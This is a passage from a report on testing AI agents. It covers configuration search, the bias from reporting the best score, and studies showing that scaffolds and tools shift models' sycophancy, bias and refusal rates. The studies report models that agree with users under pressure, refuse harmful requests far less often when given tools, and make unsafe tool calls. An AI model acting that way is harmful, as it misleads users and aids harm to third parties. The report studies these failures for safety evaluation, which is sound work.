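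A balanced design gives more precise estimates. The tester picks eight configurations, including the richest, so that each component is on in four and off in four, and all four on/off combinations of any two components appear equally often. The tester can then estimate the planner's effect by comparing the 200 runs with it to the 200 without it, with a standard error of 5 points. The same 400 runs can be used to estimate the effects of the other five components. Removing the components one at a time would take 350 runs, but the estimates would be half as precise.

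The balanced design measures average effects, so it may not reveal that two components help only in combination. The best of the 64 possible combinations also may not be among the eight tested. After the eight runs, the tester should therefore use the results to predict the best configuration and test that too.

If an agent does much better on the practice tasks than in the test, the tester may have fitted it too closely to the practice tasks. METR recommended also testing an agent with less of this fitting, to find out whether the extra fitting is lowering the test score.

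Reporting how the runs ended is important because the same score can mean very different things. Suppose a model solves 15 of 50 tasks, and 20 of its 35 failures hit the output limit. With a higher limit, the score could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent if the other outcomes stay the same. If none of the 35 failures hit a limit, 30 per cent is a much better estimate of what the model can do in that configuration. The token budget is also important to report, because success rates in some fields were still rising at tens of millions of tokens.

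### The price of choosing the best score

Reporting only the best score from several configurations also creates a bias. This is the optimiser's curse again, except that here the tester chooses the configuration.

Suppose a tester runs five configurations on 50 tasks, and the model has a 50 per cent chance of success on every task in all of them. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 7.1 points.

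The highest of five independent scores lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so the tester would report about 58 per cent for a model that solves half of the tasks. The overstatement grows with the number of configurations and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Configurations | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
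| 5 | 8.2 points | 4.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 13.2 points | 6.6 points | 4.2 points |

This is enough to change a decision. A model that solves half of the tasks has a 24 per cent chance of scoring 56 per cent or more in one configuration, but a 75 per cent chance of doing so in at least one of five. If the threshold were 55 per cent, a tester who used the best of the five scores would usually conclude that the model had crossed it.

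The overstatement is probably smaller on real tasks, because a model solves many of them every time and fails many others every time. With five configurations and 50 tasks, it falls from 8 points to about 4 if results vary between runs on only 26 per cent of the tasks, as in the calculation for the best scaffold in *ReCreate*, and the model always solves half of the rest.

The tester can remove the bias by running the winning configuration again and reporting only the new score. But with a small test, the tester will often pick the wrong configuration. Suppose one of the five configurations has a true success rate of 60 per cent and the other four have 50. With 50 tasks, the better one comes first only about 63 per cent of the time. Over many such tests, the new score would average about 56 per cent, which is below the best configuration's true rate, and the original winning score would average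 about 62, which is slightly above it. A tester who is more worried about missing a dangerous ability than about a false alarm should report both scores.

Taking the best result on each task has a much larger effect. If every task is a coin toss, five configurations together solve 97 per cent of tasks, although each solves only 50 per cent alone. If only 26 per cent of tasks are uncertain, the combined figure is 62 per cent. These figures overstate the success rate of any one configuration, but they are realistic for an attacker who can try all five and tell when one has worked. The tester can separate the benefit of retrying from real differences between configurations by also giving the best single configuration five attempts. If it also solves about 62 per cent of tasks, the other four configurations have added nothing.

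## Why the argument does not cover a model's tendencies

Testers also need to know how a model tends to behave when nobody is trying to get the most out of it, such as how often it flatters users or helps with a harmful request. These tendencies are called the model's *propensity*, while its *capability* is what it can do when it tries. Knowing that an agent can delete customer records doesn't tell testers whether it would delete them without permission in one run out of ten or in none. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to how safely a model acted under pressure.

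A model's tendencies can affect its task scores too. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because they differed in traits such as risk aversion.

### A ceiling that never moves

The dominance proof compares the best scores that any policy could reach, so it is true for tendencies but useless. Suppose the score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. A policy that refuses everything scores 100 with either 8 tools or 128, so the best possible score is the same in both configurations. Any change in a real model's refusal rate is a change in how far it falls short of that score, which can't be predicted from the proof. The same goes for *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, because a policy that disregards the user's opinion is available in every configuration.

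Developers train models to complete tasks, so a model will often use a tool that makes a task easier. This is a rough reason to expect useful tools to raise task scores, but it gives no reason to expect sycophancy to go up or down. An accounts agent that gains access to a user's old emails might do its job better and also agree with the user more often, because it knows what the user thinks. Another agent might agree less often, because it finds evidence in the same emails that the user is wrong.

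Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so one could argue that refusing is part of what a model aims at. Even then, the free-disposal argument would cover refusals only if its six assumptions held for them. In particular, adding tools that a model doesn't need would have to leave its response to a harmful request unchanged, and only an experiment can establish that.

### Six models in four configurations

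Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested how scaffolds affect several such tendencies, and registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They answered 2,617 questions from four benchmarks:

- *BBQ* (800 questions) tests for social bias. When a passage doesn't contain the answer, the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype.
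- *TruthfulQA* (817) asks about common misconceptions.
- *XSTest and OR-Bench* (500 together) mix harmful requests, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones that it should answer.
- *The sycophancy set* (500) asks for an opinion while putting social pressure on the model, for example from a user with strong views.

Each model answered in four configurations:

1. *Direct.* The model gets the question in a single call, with no scaffold.
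2. *ReAct.* The model alternates between reasoning and acting for up to five rounds. It has a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt.
3. *Multi-agent.* A second copy of the model criticises the answer, looking for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the first copy may revise it once.
4. *Map-reduce.* The model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the results. The separate calls see only their own sub-question.

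This produced 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of those excluded were 2,000 sycophancy responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so the sycophancy results cover five models.

The main test, an *omnibus test*, asked whether the share of safe answers was the same in all four configurations. It clearly wasn't (Wald χ² = 262.3 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 10⁻⁵⁵). The share was 75.9 per cent with direct calls, 75.1 with ReAct, 75.0 with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 with map-reduce. These averages combine very different effects, shown here in percentage points relative to direct calls:

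| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy set | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

Of the three scaffolds, ReAct is the closest to simply adding tools, and the models called a tool in about a quarter of their responses. ReAct's only clear effect was to make refusals less accurate. The other two scaffolds each improved some results and worsened others.

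A single change in tendency can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others. With the multi-agent scaffold, models were more likely to say that a BBQ passage didn't contain the answer. Their accuracy rose from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent on passages where that was correct, and fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on passages that did contain the answer. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied only the review instructions. A strongly worded check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points, while a minimal version changed it by less than 4 points. The wording therefore seems to matter more than the extra calls.

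Map-reduce's gain on XSTest and OR-Bench is also only partly reassuring. It lowered GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless requests from 57.1 to 37.1 per cent, but it lowered Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful requests too, from 94.4 to 83.2 per cent.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The multi-agent scaffold's 2.1-point improvement on sycophancy is statistically significant (p = 0.009 after correction for multiple comparisons). Since its critic had instructions to look for sycophancy, the result doesn't establish that a second agent helps without such instructions. It is also small next to the differences between models. These are the shares of answers that resisted the pressure to agree:

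| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Map-reduce made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so on the same questions. The two effects almost cancel, so a tester who saw only the average would conclude that map-reduce doesn't affect sycophancy.

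Gringras finds that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark. A scaffold could still have large effects on particular models, because opposite effects cancel out when averaged across models.

### Departures from the plan

When a scaffold fails to complete answers, the result can look like a change in the model's tendencies. Gringras had planned to allow 1,024 output tokens per direct call and 2,048 in the scaffolds, but a configuration error set the limit at 1,024 everywhere. Of the 625 empty responses that Gringras excluded, 519 had reached the limit. In ReAct, 3.4 per cent of Gemini's multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 1.0 per cent in direct calls. ReAct lowered Gemini's score on those questions by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 if they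 don't count. When Gringras left out Gemini, ReAct's average effect shrank from −0.8 to −0.4 points and was no longer significant.

There were several other departures:

- Gringras added Mistral Large 2 to the five planned models.
- A simpler statistical model replaced the planned one.
- The checks on alternative analyses covered 18 main and 384 exploratory versions instead of the planned 1,000 to 2,000.
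- The original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras registered a new set in an addendum.

Another concern is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. When Opus is excluded from the results, map-reduce still lowers the average by 5.6 points, but the small average effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant.

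The map-reduce loss is robust, but part of it comes from the benchmarks' question format. Most are multiple-choice, and the separate calls rarely included the options. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4.

### Refusals with and without tools

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests with images, such as a photo of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. Each model answered once without tools and once with four tools for examining images. On all three benchmarks, every model failed to refuse more often with tools than without them. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 20.8 to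 25.5 per cent.

The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so Takehi and colleagues varied tools and prompt structure separately for five of the models. Adding tools raised the failure rate by about 4 percentage points with either prompt, while changing the prompt shifted it by at most half a point. The tools' output also made little difference, with failure rates of 34.2 per cent for a fake zoom tool that returned the original image and 34.0 per cent for a real one.

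Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results bury the harmful request in a longer prompt. They found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but a model that refuses at once does not need to call a tool, so the calls may be a result of not refusing. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer reduced failures, which is better evidence for their explanation.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the step from chat to tool use into stages. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks in each stage. These are the refusal rates for four of the models:

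| Model | Plain chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but their refusal rates differed by 68 points when they were told to use tools. A chat test would not have revealed this difference. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models even though they were told to answer in words, so the tools' presence was not inert.

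The sizes of these drops are less certain than their direction. Rodríguez and colleagues scored the first two conditions with a judge model and the others by checking for calls to the relevant tools, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. They also found that the models' internal states still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. The models seem to have kept the ability to recognise harm but become less likely to act on that recognition, which is a change in propensity without a matching loss of capability.

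Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat requests with matching requests that named specific tools. Across five open-weight models, 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matching tool version. This measure can only find changes for the worse, because it leaves out requests that the model failed to refuse in chat. For three of the models, unsafe tool calls were less common overall than failures to refuse in chat. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, failed to refuse 37 per cent of harmful requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 17 per cent with tools. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a model with tools can also help with a harmful request in words.

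A model may also have a low rate of unsafe actions because it rarely acts. Command R 7B called a tool on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. A scaffold that got it to use tools more often could raise its rate of unsafe actions without changing how it judges requests.

### Testing the configurations people will use

Tools lowered refusals often enough in these studies that a tester should expect this again, but that doesn't make the richest configuration the worst case for every tendency. Two of the five models in Gringras's sycophancy test were most sycophantic with map-reduce, and the other three were least sycophantic with it. Task scores don't identify the worst case either. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), one scaffold made a model both less accurate on science questions and less safe, while another raised accuracy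 by 14 points with no change in the safety measure.

A developer therefore has to measure a tendency in the configurations that people will use. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B receives 90 per cent of its harmful requests in chat and 10 per cent in an agent that acts through tools. At the rates that Rodríguez and colleagues measured, it would fail to refuse

0.9 × 5.9 + 0.1 × 90.4 ≈ 14.4 per cent

of them, more than twice the 5.9 per cent that a chat test would find. A malicious user who can choose the configuration will choose the agent, where the figure is 90.4 per cent. For that user, the tester needs the lowest refusal rate in any configuration within reach, and finding it takes the same kind of search as finding the strongest configuration for a dangerous capability.

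Small changes to a product can make earlier results out of date. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), rewording the general instructions changed the tool-use safety of six leading models by 21 to 57 points, depending on the model. Rare behaviour also takes many runs to detect. An agent that does nothing unsafe in 300 test runs could still act unsafely in about 1 per cent of runs, or 10,000 in a million.

A company that sells a finished product can test the few configurations it offers, but a developer that lets customers connect their own tools can test only a sample of the possible configurations. Customers who build new ones therefore need to run their own safety tests.
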